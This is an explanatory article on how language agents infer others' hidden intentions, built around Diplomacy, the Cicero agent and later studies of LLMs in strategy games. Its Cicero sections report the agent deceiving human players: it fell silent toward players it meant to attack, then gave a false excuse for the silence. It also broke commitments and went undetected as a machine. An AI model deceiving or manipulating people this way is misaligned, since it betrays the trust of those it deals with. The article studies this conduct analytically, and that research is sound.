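# Inferring hidden intentions: why language agents find it hard, and whether training them to predict intentions helps

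## What does it mean to infer a hidden intention, and how is it measured?

A language agent is a language model that chooses actions or messages over many steps in an environment, such as a negotiation or a strategy game. It usually shares that environment with other agents, human or artificial, whose next actions depend on plans they don't reveal. An agent that can infer those plans from moves and messages can defend itself in time, or leave a task to a partner who is already handling it. Psychologists have studied this skill in people for decades, and research on language agents takes most of its concepts from psychology and its mathematics from decision theory.

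The board game Diplomacy, published in 1959, gives a simple example. Seven players each command a European power in the years before the First World War. They negotiate, write their orders in secret and reveal them all at once, and there are no dice. Suppose the English player has promised to support a French attack on Belgium next turn, and now moves a fleet from London to the Channel. From there the fleet can support the attack, or it can land at Brest, on the French coast, which the French player has left empty.

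### Intention, belief, desire and action

The French player has seen an action (the fleet's move) and a message (the promise), and has to infer the rest. The English player may want Brest, which is a desire, and may think that nobody is guarding it, which is a belief. Neither amounts to a plan. Most Diplomacy players usually want most of the board but attack only a small part of it.

An intention is what another agent plans to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) distinguishes it from desire by its element of commitment. Someone who intends to do something has decided to do it, and does not just want it more than the alternatives. The same entry describes "pure intending", where a person intends to write a book review but has not yet opened the book. Philosophers disagree over whether intention is a state of mind or a way of being already under way with an action,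 though most take the first view. Intentions are hard to measure because they can exist before any visible step. They can also go unfulfilled. The English player may order the landing and find a French army in the way, or may change their mind overnight.

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and to use these to predict what they will do. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of an onlooker who sees a woman searching her purse and supposes that she wants something, perhaps her phone, and thinks it is in there. Opponent modelling is a broader and more technical term for predicting another player's behaviour or hidden state from observations, and researchers use it for partners as well as rivals. An opponent model need not include mental states, so a tally of how often the English player has broken promises would count.

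This kind of reasoning can nest. The French player uses first-order reasoning in thinking that the English player intends to attack. If the English player thinks that the French player suspects an attack, that is second-order reasoning, a belief about somebody else's belief, and it might lead the English player to feint or send a more soothing message. *Conveying Intention by Motions With Awareness of Information Asymmetry* applies both levels to intentions, with an observer who has a belief about an actor's intention and an actor who has a belief about the observer's belief. De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij give an everyday second-order example in *Higher-order theory of mind in Tacit Communication Game*: Alice believes that Bob does not know about the surprise party Carol is throwing for him. Numbering varies between papers. In *EnactToM*, a set of household tasks for teams of agents, Juneja,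 Lu and colleagues (2026) classify noticing a gap in one's own knowledge as order 1 and reasoning about what a partner knows as order 2, so an "order 2" score there corresponds to what most authors call first-order.

### Inverse planning

How far should the fleet's move change the French player's mind? The standard formal answer comes from Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*. Planning takes a goal and produces actions that serve it. Inverse planning starts with the actions and asks which goals would have produced them, on the assumption that the agent acts more or less rationally. Bayes' rule does the inversion:

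P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment)

The last factor is the prior, the probability of the goal before anyone has moved. The factor before it is the likelihood, the probability of the observed actions if the agent had that goal. To get each goal's posterior probability, one multiplies its prior by its likelihood and divides the product by the sum of the products for all candidate goals, so that the posteriors add up to one.

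Suppose the French player starts with a probability of 0.3 that the English player intends to attack and 0.7 that the alliance is sincere. An attacker would send the fleet into the Channel with probability 0.8, because that is the way to Brest. A sincere ally would do so with probability 0.2, because the North Sea is just as useful for helping against Belgium and wouldn't alarm anyone. After seeing the fleet enter the Channel, the French player multiplies each starting probability by the probability of that move, which gives 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 for attack and 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 for alliance. The posterior probability of attack is 0.24/0.38, or about 0.63. That is about double the starting value, but there is still a probability of about 0.37 that the alliance is sincere.

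The same calculation applies to the promise. If attackers and allies would both promise support nine times in ten, the products are 0.27 and 0.63, and the posterior for attack is 0.27/0.90, which is 0.3 again. A message that both types would send equally often carries no information about which type sent it, however warm its wording. It would become informative only if one type sent it more often, for instance because a lie would hurt the liar later. *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* models a contest between two artificial agents in which one knows it is being observed and distorts its signals, as a house buyer feigns disinterest, and the wary observer discounts what it sees. Players can disguise their moves too. An English player who foresees that France will read a move into the Channel as a sign of attack may take a slower route, and the 0.8 in the calculation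 is then too high.

Baker and colleagues derived the likelihoods from a model of a planner that picks better actions more often than worse ones, with a parameter β for how consistently it does so. If the fleet had only the two routes to choose from, doubling β would change the likelihoods from 0.8 and 0.2 to roughly 0.94 and 0.06, raising the posterior for attack from 0.63 to 0.87. Halving β would instead lower the posterior to 0.46. So two observers who share a prior and watch the same move can still disagree about the intention behind it, because one assumes the mover picks better actions more consistently than the other does.

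To test whether people reason this way, Baker and colleagues showed 16 participants short animations of a dot moving through a maze towards one of three marked goals, paused the film partway and asked which goal the dot was pursuing. They compared the answers with several versions of the inverse-planning model and with a crude rule based only on the dot's latest step. The version that fitted best in this first experiment allowed the goal to change along the way, which is also the natural assumption about an ally in Diplomacy. On many of the paths, though, the crude rule and the full model gave much the same answer, so the researchers had to design more complicated paths to tell them apart. Tests of language agents constantly run into the same problem, because they can't detect a shortcut (a surface pattern that gives the right answer without any reasoning about minds) when it leads to the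 same answer as real reasoning about intentions.

A forecast is a stated probability for another agent's next action or plan. Averaging the action's probability under each goal, weighted by the posterior over goals, gives the forecast. If an attacker would land at Brest next turn with probability 0.9 and an ally with probability 0.05, the forecast for a landing is 0.63 × 0.9 + 0.37 × 0.05, or about 0.59. Before the fleet moved, the forecast would have been about 0.31.

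Inverse planning treats every action as part of a plan, but people often act from habit, as Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2016) point out in *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind*. It also needs a list of candidate goals, which researchers have usually written by hand. They can do this for a maze with three goals, but a seven-player negotiation has no obvious list.

In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025) tried to get round the second difficulty by having a language model propose the hypotheses and estimate the likelihoods, then computing the posterior with ordinary arithmetic. One of their tests separates belief from desire. A walker passes an open Chinese restaurant on the way to a Japanese one that is still out of sight, finds it closed, turns round and eats Chinese. The sensible conclusion is that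 the walker likes Japanese food best and did not know the restaurant was closed. Given 20 hypotheses, GPT-4o alone assigned that one a probability of 1.2%, while the hybrid assigned it 48.4%. Two popular prompting methods that have the model reason in repeated rounds grew more confident that the walker preferred Chinese food, making the easy mistake of treating the final action as the desire. GPT-4o is an old model, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones.

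### From history to payoff

Inference is only useful to an agent if it changes what the agent does. Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026), in *Beyond Successful Play*, who study a two-action game of hide-and-seek, set out the whole route as a chain:

history → forecast → best response → action → payoff

The history is everything the agent has observed. The agent uses it to forecast what the other player will do. The best response is the choice with the highest expected payoff if that forecast is right. The action is what the agent actually does, which may differ from the best response. Both players' actions determine the payoff, and the round then becomes part of the history for the next decision.

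In the Diplomacy case, suppose that by guarding Brest, the French army gives up one supply centre (a city that players compete for) that it could have captured elsewhere, and that an unopposed landing would lose France the equivalent of two. Guarding is then the best response whenever the forecast probability of a landing is above 0.5. The army should march at 0.31 and stay at 0.59, so reading the fleet correctly changes the decision. If a landing would instead lose France the equivalent of four centres, the threshold would drop to 0.25 and the army should stay on either forecast. An observer who saw only the army's move could not then tell whether the French player had understood the fleet's intention.

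Lim, Tio and Ong (2020), in *Improving Multi-Agent Cooperation using Theory of Mind*, built an agent that infers its partner's intentions and acts on them in a cooperative kitchen game modelled on *Overcooked*. The agent applies Bayes' rule to the partner's last step to estimate which job the partner is heading for, such as fetching or chopping an onion, and gives up its own choice of job if the partner is better placed to do it. It ignores the possibility that the partner is modelling its intentions too. People teamed with this agent scored about 122 points more per map than people teamed with an equally good planner that ignored intentions, in a game where a dish served instantly earns 150. Inferring intentions therefore helped, but Lim and colleagues also observe that the agent's decision rule amounts to a simple heuristic of leaving a job alone if the other player wants it too and stands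 closer.

### What each kind of test measures

The oldest tests use written stories and are based on a task for small children. Jill puts a toy in a drawer and leaves the room, and someone moves the toy to a cupboard. The children are asked where Jill will look when she comes back. Younger children say the cupboard, where the toy is, while older ones say the drawer, where Jill thinks it is. Versions for language models typically follow the format described in *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* (2026): a story, a question and answer options, with the model as a third-person observer of a static world. These tests measure whether a model can judge what someone is thinking from what has happened so far. The model doesn't act in the story and has no stake in it. Since the stories resemble thousands of others in the training data, a right answer may also reflect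 a familiar pattern, and Xie and colleagues note that small changes to a scenario can alter performance.

In a fixed-history test, the agent reads a record of real play, round by round, and forecasts the other player's next move. Its forecasts don't change the record, so every agent sees the same evidence, and the scores compare only how well agents forecast from it. The test leaves out an important part of the problem, because an agent in a real game partly creates its own evidence. In Diplomacy, for example, a French player who never leaves Brest empty won't find out who would have taken it.

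In live play, the agent's actions change what it sees next, and its opponents are forming views about it at the same time. *MINDGAMES* (2026), a live arena for games between language models, argues for such tests for these reasons. However, the result is usually a payoff or a win rate, which comes at the end of a chain of steps, so a low score does not show which step failed. A high score may also mislead, since *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) warns that it may reflect surface heuristics without any modelling of beliefs.

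Much of the literature sorts these tests into literal and functional theory of mind, terms from *Position* (Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2024). Literal theory of mind is the ability to predict what others will do. Functional theory of mind is the ability to adapt one's behaviour to them rationally. Riemer and colleagues measure it by regret, the difference between what the best response would have earned and what the agent earned. *DialToM* (2026), a test built on dialogues, cites the same definitions but counts forecasting as functional, whereas Riemer and colleagues would count it as literal. Because the labels are used inconsistently, it is safer to classify a score by the link of the chain it belongs to.

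Some researchers use the same task to score both what agents can report about their partners and whether they act on it successfully. In *EnactToM*, agents with different private information carry out a household job together, and at the end the experimenters ask each one what another agent knows. On the hard half of the tasks, none of seven frontier models completed a single task in all three attempts, but on average they answered 45.0% of the questions correctly. Requiring three successes is stricter than taking an average. On plain averages, Gemini-Pro completed 6.7% of the hard tasks and answered 63.3% of the questions correctly. That gap is still wide, but Juneja and colleagues generated the hard tasks mostly from examples that leading models had failed to complete, which may have widened it. On the standard half, the same model completed 39.2% of tasks and answered only 27.5% of the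 questions correctly. Scores for reporting what a partner knows and for acting on it clearly differ, but either can be higher.

### Scoring a forecast

Squared error is the usual measure of a forecast. If an agent gives probability q̂ to an action whose true probability is q, its error is (q̂ − q)², and its score is the mean over all rounds. A perfect score is zero. Squaring makes one large miss count for more than several small ones that add up to the same amount.

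Researchers know the true probability q only when the opponent is a program whose workings they can read. When the opponent is a person or another language model, they see only the action it took, so they replace q with 1 if the predicted action happened and 0 if it did not, which gives the Brier score. A forecaster who knows nothing about the opponent can say 0.5 every time and score exactly 0.25, so any score above 0.25 is worse than uninformed guessing.

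Neither score measures intention directly. Both grade a forecast of behaviour, and an agent could get the behaviour right for the wrong reasons.

### Good play with a poor forecast

In a game with two actions, an agent wins a point if it matches its opponent and loses one otherwise. The agent should play the first action whenever it forecasts a probability above 0.5 that the opponent will play it. Forecasts of 0.55 and 0.95 therefore lead to the same choice and the same payoff.

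If the opponent's true probability of playing the first action is 0.6, the squared error of the 0.55 forecast is 0.0025 and that of the 0.95 forecast is 0.1225, 49 times as much. Both agents still choose the best action every round and earn 0.2 points a round on average. The second agent's expected Brier score is about 0.36, which is worse than that of somebody who always forecasts 0.5. Yet that person earns nothing on average, because they have no reason to prefer either action and choose by coin toss.

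An agent can also predict well and play badly. Riemer and colleagues had several open models play a hundred rounds of rock, paper, scissors against an opponent that made the same move every time. When asked, LLAMA-2 70B predicted the opponent's move correctly 96.8% of the time. If it had acted on those predictions, it would have fallen short of perfect play by about 0.05 points a round. It actually fell short by 0.97 points, while a player choosing at random would have fallen short by 1. This shows that asking an agent for a prediction, even a very easy one, is no substitute for watching it play, though the weakness of a 2023 model proves nothing about the agents of 2026.

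Researchers disagree more deeply about whether inferring an intention requires a model of another mind. Riemer and colleagues argue that it doesn't. A predictor may rely on a cue that is merely correlated with what the other agent is considering, but they see no practical difference if it predicts and adapts well. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* likewise credits an agent with theory of mind if it behaves as though it kept and updated models of others. Xie and colleagues require more. They treat better play as evidence of adaptation, and think a claim about theory of mind would also need accurate forecasts in live play and tasks where reasoning about beliefs leads to different actions than following a simpler rule. The first view seems right for an agent that will only ever meet one familiar opponent. The stricter standard becomes useful when opponents change,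 because a cue that happened to track one opponent's plans may be unrelated to the next one's.

### Where training comes in

Supervised fine-tuning is further training of a model on examples that include the right output. The choice of output determines which step of the chain the model learns. A model learns to choose an action from game histories paired with the correct move, and to forecast the opponent's action from the same histories paired with the probability that the opponent will make each move.

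Reinforcement learning does not use worked answers. The model tries something, receives a reward based on how well it went, and training makes the rewarded outputs more likely. Training is outcome-only when the reward depends only on task results, such as winning. It can produce strong players, but it affects the earlier steps in the chain only through the final result. In the matching game above, rewarding wins does not push an agent to correct a forecast of 0.95 to 0.6, because both forecasts earn the same reward.

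An auxiliary objective is an extra training target alongside the main one. A Diplomacy agent might learn both to win and to predict each rival's next orders, with training correcting its predictions even in games it wins. Trainers hope that better predictions will lead to better decisions, particularly against players the agent has not met before. Training needs a correct answer to compare each prediction with, but intentions can't be observed directly, so trainers usually use what the other player did next. If the English player orders a landing and a French army repels it, the written order still records the plan, while the map shows only a fleet in the Channel. If the player meant to attack but decided against it before writing the order, neither the order nor the map shows the original intention.

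## How did Cicero predict intentions in Diplomacy, and what did that achieve?

Cicero, which Meta released in November 2022, was the first AI agent to play the full game of Diplomacy, including negotiation, at the level of strong human players. It is small and old by 2026 standards, with a 2.7-billion-parameter language model, and it can only play Diplomacy. But its designers built it around explicit predictions of what each player would do next, and an independent group later compared what Cicero and its human opponents said with what they did.

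### Why the game tests intention inference

The Diplomacy map has 34 supply centres, and a player who holds 18 of them wins outright. Each turn, a player orders each unit to hold its position, move to a neighbouring region or support another unit. A fleet can instead carry an army across water. One unit attacking one defender fails because their strengths are equal, so an attacker needs support, which can come from the same player's units or another player's. If a German army holds Belgium, a French army attacking alone will fail, but with support from an English fleet it attacks with a strength of two against one and takes the region. Players who can't find a partner therefore make little progress.

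Before each round of orders, any two players may talk in private, and their promises aren't binding. If England promises to send a fleet to help France, France has to decide whether to count on it before seeing whether it arrives, and without knowing what England has told Germany.

An agent for two-player chess or poker can largely ignore such questions, because by playing against itself it can learn a strategy that, on average, no opponent can beat. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, point out that this guarantee no longer holds when players need to cooperate, because an agent trained against copies of itself may settle on habits that no human ally shares. An earlier agent they trained through self-play was superhuman at two-player versions of Diplomacy but did poorly in games with several people.

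### Why imitation made an agent gullible

The team obtained 125,261 games from webDiplomacy.net, about 40,000 of which included dialogue, with nearly 13 million messages in total. They used these games to train a model to predict the orders of all seven players from the board, the recent orders and one player's conversations. They trained it by imitation alone, using the orders that people actually gave as the correct answers.

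On its own, this model was easy to fool. In one position it gave a probability of about 94% that England would ship an army to Norway, the natural follow-up to its opening. When the researchers added a message in which Russia thanked England for agreeing to send the army to Belgium, the model gave Belgium 85%, even though England had made no such agreement. Meta's announcement of the system, *CICERO* (2022), describes the same weakness with a player who says they are glad the agent will be moving out of Paris. In human games people rarely send such thanks unless there has been an agreement, so the model had learned that thanks and compliance go together, but not that the agreement causes both.

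Cicero also scored higher against some opponents simply by sending more messages. In simulated games against six agents that only imitated people, its average score rose from 32.0% to 50.4% when the team let it send about four times as many messages. Against six copies of Cicero, the same change raised its score only from 14.3% to 15.7%, which is within the margin of error. Bakhtin and colleagues think the imitators had learned from the human data that players who send many friendly messages tend to make friendly moves. This is a shortcut in the sense of the previous section, and a talkative opponent could exploit it.

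### Planning that stays close to human play

Cicero corrected the imitation model's predictions with a planning algorithm called piKL. The algorithm assumes that each player wants a good final score but also tends to do what people usually do in that position, after that conversation. With the other players' choices held fixed, it predicts:

P(orders) ∝ P_imitation(orders) × exp(value(orders) / λ)

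The first factor comes from the imitation model. The value is the share of the final score that the player can expect after giving those orders, and λ sets how closely the prediction follows the imitation model. A larger λ describes a player who calculates less and is more likely to do what the conversation suggests. The inverse, 1/λ, has the same role as β in inverse planning, where β measured how consistently an agent picks better actions.

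In the example of Russia's false thanks, suppose England's only choices are Belgium, with probability 0.85, and Norway, with probability 0.15, and that Norway is worth 0.03 more of the final score. With λ at 0.01, the exponential multiplies the odds of Norway by about 20, and its predicted probability rises to 78%. With λ at 0.1, it multiplies the odds by only 1.35, and the probability rises only to 19%. Cicero treated each player as drawn at random from a range of types, with λ running from 0.001 to 0.3 before adjustment for how volatile the position was.

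Each player's best orders depend on everyone else's, so the algorithm repeated the calculation many times, updating each player's predicted orders in response to the others'. A separate network supplied the values. It was trained by reinforcement learning in self-play, with a penalty for straying too far from how humans play. This network took no messages as input, so conversation affected the predictions only through the imitation model.

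A player's promise raised the probability of the promised orders, and the value term lowered it again if breaking the promise would benefit that player. Cicero did not try to classify messages as honest or deceptive. Its forecasts also had to account for what each player knew. If Cicero had agreed with Austria to attack Turkey, its forecast for Turkey shouldn't assume that Turkey had heard about the plan. The designers therefore based each forecast only on Cicero's conversation with that player. Restricting the model's input in this way kept separate what each player knew, which people have to keep track of for themselves.

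After predicting what the other players would do, Cicero chose its own orders by expected value, with a small bonus for orders that matched its conversations. In the example above, an advantage of about half a percentage point of the final score would have outweighed Russia's false thanks.

In one test position, Cicero plays France and offers England a truce during a naval fight. If England accepts, Cicero predicts an 85% chance that the English fleet will leave the Channel, so it pulls back its own fleet and starts moving its armies away from the coast. If England replies that it cannot trust France, Cicero predicts about a 90% chance that England will attack, so it attacks Edinburgh and keeps its armies where they are. If England accepts on condition that France also withdraws its armies from Kiel and Holland, Cicero withdraws the fleet but leaves the armies in place, because moving them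 would expose it too much.

### Labelling messages with intents

Cicero also had to write messages that served its plans. The team trained the dialogue model to base each message on an "intent", a list of the orders that the sender and recipient would most probably give for this turn and the next few if the conversation ended right after that message. An intent doesn't include what either player wants or believes.

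People on webDiplomacy had not recorded their intents, so the team had to label the messages automatically. The simplest labels, the orders that the two players gave at the end of the turn, would be wrong if the sender was lying or a later message changed the plan. To reduce errors from lying, the team estimated how likely each turn was to be followed by a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn" at the start of the next, and discarded the 5% of turns with the highest scores. They trained a model on the rest to predict orders from dialogue. To deal with later changes of plan, they gave this model the conversation only up to the message being labeled, followed by two invented messages in which both players confirmed that they had entered their orders.

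On 194 messages that the researchers annotated by hand, the predicted orders included the ones mentioned in the message 97% of the time, compared with 77% for a basic version of the model. This figure measures how well the intention labels match what a message proposes. If a player wrote "I'll support you into Sweden" while planning the opposite, the label "support into Sweden" would still count as correct. Later projects have taken their intention labels from other sources.

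During play, the planner supplied the intents. For its own side, Cicero used the orders it was planning to give, which made its messages honest by default. For the recipient's side, it considered orders that the recipient was likely to give and that people might discuss, and chose the ones that were best for Cicero. Two expert players rated messages written for 126 positions and found that 93% of the messages that used intents were consistent with the agent's plan, compared with 83% of those from a model that did not use intents.

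### Filters and silences

Several filters then screened each message. Sixteen classifiers checked for nonsense and rejected about 53% of drafts in live games. Another filter removed messages that made Cicero's planned orders look less likely. The last filter was needed because an agent that honestly describes its plans will warn its victims. For each of eight drafts, Cicero predicted how the recipient would respond and how that response would affect its own expected score. If these scores differed enough, it discarded the worst three drafts.

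In *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on the project, describes an effect of the filters that human players could notice. Once Cicero had decided to attack someone, every honest draft gave something away and failed the filter, so Cicero stopped writing to that player. On the next turn it quite often apologised for not having seen their message in time, an excuse that worked surprisingly well the first time. Zijlstra supposes that it wrote this because people in the training data often do after a silence.

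### Forty games against people

Between 19 August and 13 October 2022, Cicero played 40 games and sent 5,277 messages in an anonymous online league with five-minute negotiation turns. Its average score was 25.8%, more than double the 12.4% average of its 82 human opponents. Among participants who had played more than one game, it ranked in the top 10%, and only three people had a higher average. The comparison with opponents slightly overstates Cicero's lead, because the seven scores in a game add up to 100%, so a strong player lowers everyone else's. An equal share would be 14.3%, and Cicero scored 1.8 times that.

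Cicero's opponents did not know they were playing against a machine. One mentioned a suspicion in a chat after a game, but nobody exposed Cicero. Bakhtin and colleagues attribute this partly to the fast format, in which people make mistakes like Cicero's.

A less quoted result, which bears more directly on intentions, is that conversation made Cicero's orders fit better with what other players went on to do. The team compared Cicero's final orders in these games with the orders it would have given at the start of the same turns, before anyone had spoken. They counted the support Cicero gave to or received from other players for moves that actually took place. The average rose from 2.1 per game for the initial orders to 2.6 for the final ones, compared with 3.5 for the human players. These figures don't show how often Cicero learned a partner's plan and how often the partner adopted a plan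 that Cicero had proposed.

### Comparing plans, words and orders

Scores do not measure whether an agent negotiates well. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) was the first study to measure this separately. It used three records for each player and turn: the initial plan, which is the set of orders the player would give before any talking; the stated intention, which is what the player then says they will do; and the final orders, which the player submits.

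The researchers asked human players to enter their planned moves before negotiations opened, and read Cicero's from its internal logs. To extract stated intentions from free-form chat, they trained a parser that turns a sentence into a formal structure with a unit, an action and a place. Annotators labeled 8,878 utterances for this purpose, about half of which contained no move. Training on Diplomacy messages raised the parser's agreement with the human annotations from 22.8 to 66.6 out of 100.

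With P for a player's initial plan, F for their final orders and m for an order mentioned in a message, the two main definitions are short:

- Broken commitment: a player promises m, or agrees to it, and m is not in that player's F.
- Persuasion: a player suggests m to another, and m is in the other player's F but was not in their P.

Suppose Germany plans to move a fleet to the North Sea, and England suggests Sweden instead. England has persuaded Germany if the fleet goes to Sweden. If Germany agrees to Sweden and then attacks Norway, it has broken a commitment. The researchers took the idea of broken commitments from *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods* (Kramár, Eccles and colleagues, 2022), a DeepMind study of agents that negotiate formal contracts. Kramár and colleagues found that groups of these agents were vulnerable to members that broke agreements, and that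 punishing those members removed much of the advantage they gained by doing so.

### What language added in self-play

Wongkamjan and colleagues first ran 180 games in which Cicero played all seven powers. In each game, three randomly chosen powers could communicate and the other four played in silence. The three used ordinary language in a third of the games. In another third, only their messages about moves got through, and in the rest they sent random messages from old games.

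The condition restricted to moves did best, adding about 0.2 supply centres compared with random messages. The 95% interval ran from −0.5 to 0.9, so the true effect may be zero. Playing as France added 2.8 centres compared with playing as Russia, the middling power. The researchers conclude that tactics drive Cicero's performance and that its ability to communicate plays no clear role in how often it wins.

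### Two dozen games with people

They then paid players recruited from Diplomacy forums to play 24 games, with two to four people in each and Cicero in the remaining seats. Negotiation turns lasted ten minutes. The players knew that an AI was playing. They marked every message they sent as a lie or not, and every message they received as a suspected lie or not.

Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, but it held 99 of the 168 seats, so it would have won about 14 if all the players had been equally good. The average number of supply centres at the end is better evidence of its strength. As Austria, Cicero finished with 7.9 and people with 1.0. As Turkey, Cicero finished with 6.9 and people with 1.1. The difference was small for Italy, with 4.1 for Cicero and 3.9 for people.

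On communication the order was reversed:

| Sender and recipient | Messages | Broken commitments detected | Persuasion attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human to human | 2,276 | 35 (1.5%) | 21.1% |
| Human to Cicero | 5,151 | 63 (1.2%) | 8.6% |
| Cicero to human | 6,960 | 53 (0.76%) | 10.9% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 13,319 | 77 (0.6%) | 7.0% |

People and Cicero both attempted persuasion in about 8% of their messages, but people succeeded with other people about twice as often as Cicero did. Of the messages the detector flagged as persuasion, 81% were flagged correctly. The detector for broken commitments was right only about half the time, so the counts of broken commitments are useful mainly for comparing groups, and only if the errors were spread evenly among them.

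People suspected Cicero of lying in 14.4% of the messages it sent them, and suspected each other in 7.1%. These suspicions were unreliable. Of the 162 messages between humans that recipients marked as lies, the senders had marked only five as lies. People also admitted lying in 5.3% of their messages to Cicero (273 messages) and 2.0% of their messages to one another (45 messages).

Wongkamjan and colleagues report that people could reliably identify Cicero, but their figures are weaker evidence of this than they look. They use the F-score, which combines the share of accusations that were right with the share of Ciceros found. It rose from 0.58 after the first turn to 0.81 at the end, and reached 0.77 even among first-time players. Roughly two thirds of a person's opponents were Cicero, so someone who accused every opponent would score about 0.8.

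The low rate of broken commitments also bears on a dispute about Cicero's honesty. *AI Deception* (2023), a survey of deceptive behaviour in AI systems, accuses Cicero of a clear pattern of breaking its commitments, and describes a game in which it attacked Russia after a non-aggression agreement. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) also classes Cicero as deceptive, arguing that the effect on the target matters, not the designers' aim. Cicero did betray players, but by the count above it broke commitments to people about half as often as they broke commitments to each other. Many of the false expectations it gave its allies came from its silence, which neither the players' lie labels nor the commitment detector could pick up.

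### Did Cicero infer intentions or win by tactics?

Bakhtin and colleagues describe Cicero as inferring players' beliefs and intentions from its conversations. The tactical reading has since become common, and *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), which tests general-purpose language models on the game, repeats it. That reading rests mainly on the self-play result, which covers a narrow case. The gain of 0.2 supply centres was measured against random chatter in games where most players were silent, so even a fluent negotiator had only two others to talk to.

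In a different comparison, Bakhtin and colleagues, who built Cicero, put one altered copy against six ordinary ones. A copy that neither sent messages nor took any into account, while the others kept talking, scored 10.5% instead of 14.3%, a drop of about a quarter. A copy whose value estimates came only from human games, without reinforcement learning, scored 8.2%. Removing the intents made no measurable difference, with a score of 14.5%. Bakhtin and colleagues warn that matches between bots are a limited way to judge dialogue, but these results suggest that conversation helped Cicero and that tactical judgement helped it more.

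Neither group has settled the matter for games with people. Settling it would require comparing the normal Cicero with a muted one against human opponents, an experiment Wongkamjan and colleagues had planned but not yet run. The league results also don't include how often Cicero correctly predicted people's orders. The evidence is mostly about the last step in the chain from history to payoff.

The two readings also overlap more than the dispute implies, because knowing what a player stands to gain can help reveal what they intend. In *Should I Trust You?*, Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025) used Cicero's value network to detect lies in messages between people. For each proposal, they calculated how attractive it would be to the recipient if it were honest, how much the recipient would lose if the sender betrayed them, and how much the sender would gain from the betrayal. A classifier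 given these three numbers and the text of the message caught 19 of 80 lies and wrongly flagged only one truthful message. The network had not been trained on conversations, but it helped identify offers that were too good to be true. Most of the lies the classifier missed contained no specific move to evaluate.

Cicero inferred intentions in a limited sense. It assumed that every player wanted a higher score, and predicted each player's orders for the current turn from what the player had said and which moves would raise that score. It could not represent a player who cared more about revenge than about winning, and it did not model how a message or a betrayal would affect a relationship later in the game.

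### What a final order reveals

Both projects relied on final orders as evidence of what players had intended. An order shows what a player had decided by the deadline, but not what they intended when they made a promise. A player who breaks a promise may have been lying when they made it, changed their mind after hearing from someone else, or entered the wrong order. In all three cases, the stated intention and the final order differ in the same way.

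A check by Wongkamjan and colleagues shows how large the gap between intention and action can be. Experts reviewed 1,611 messages from human players and judged 16 to be lies, but the senders had marked 13 of those 16 as truthful when they wrote them. In one game, France agreed to keep Burgundy clear, labelled the message as true, and then moved into Burgundy. Unless the French player was also deceiving the researchers, the promise was sincere and the intention changed. In that case, an agent that predicted at the time of the message that France would stay out would have been right about the player's intention but wrong about the order.

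The reverse error was more common, with the experts recognising only three of the 75 messages that senders had marked as lies. Many lies in Diplomacy are about friendship or long-term alliance, and no single order contradicts them. For example, a human playing Italy assured Turkey that they were open to working together against Austria, which the researchers count as a deception their detector could not catch. The parser also had trouble with conditional promises. When Italy promised to retreat to Budapest if Turkey dislodged its army from Serbia, the parser misread this as a promise to move to Serbia and recorded a broken commitment.

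The initial plan provides some of the missing information, since it shows what a player intended before anyone tried to influence them. But with only that plan and the final orders, researchers can't distinguish a player who took up a suggestion from one who reached the same idea alone, and the definition of persuasion counts both. To tell them apart, researchers would have to ask players for their plans repeatedly during the negotiation, which might itself change what the players decide.

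## How well do general-purpose models read their rivals?

Since Cicero, researchers have tested general-purpose language models in Diplomacy and other games that involve alliances and deception, often with little more than a prompt explaining the rules. Most studies record who won, and some also classify the players' messages. Few researchers ask the models to predict what their rivals will do and then score the predictions. The evidence about intention inference is therefore mostly indirect, and its value depends on whether something else could explain the results.

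### Diplomacy with and without talk

A player who can read intentions in messages ought to do better once the game allows talk, at least against players who read them less well. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SPIN-Bench*, compared the same models in silent and negotiated games of Diplomacy with four agents. The strongest planner, OpenAI's o1, did much worse when it could negotiate:

| Model | Supply centres (silent → negotiating) | Regions controlled (silent → negotiating) | Peaceful messages per hostile one |
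|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 17 → 10 | 37 → 18 | 9.26 |
| o1-preview | 15 → 11 | 38 → 26 | 2.04 |
| GPT-4o | 15 → 17 | 28 → 29 | 3.16 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 7 → 8 | 14 → 19 | 2.76 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 16 → 16 | 22 → 27 | 0.95 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 → 5 | 1 → 7 | 0.83 |

Yao and colleagues conclude that heavy social interaction disrupts the reasoning of otherwise capable planners. Their figures on orders make this doubtful. When o1 negotiated, 85% of its moves and 83% of its attacks succeeded, compared with 70% and 44% when it did not. It gave fewer orders when it negotiated, but if negotiating had disrupted its reasoning, a larger share of those orders should also have failed.

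Another possibility is that o1 made peace too often. Other players accepted 67% of its proposals, the highest share of any model, and it sent about nine peaceful messages for each hostile one. A player who keeps agreeing not to attack will capture less. But o1-preview was less peaceable than GPT-4o, and it lost ground while GPT-4o gained. Chance may also explain part of the pattern, since Diplomacy results vary a great deal from game to game and the models that did best without messages had the most to lose.

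Yao and colleagues came closest to measuring inference with a perspective-taking score, for which another language model marked the messages that referred to other players' intentions. Claude 3.5 Haiku scored highest, at 0.47, and finished with five supply centres, the fewest of the six. The score counts mentions of intentions, so a player can score highly while being wrong about its rivals' plans.

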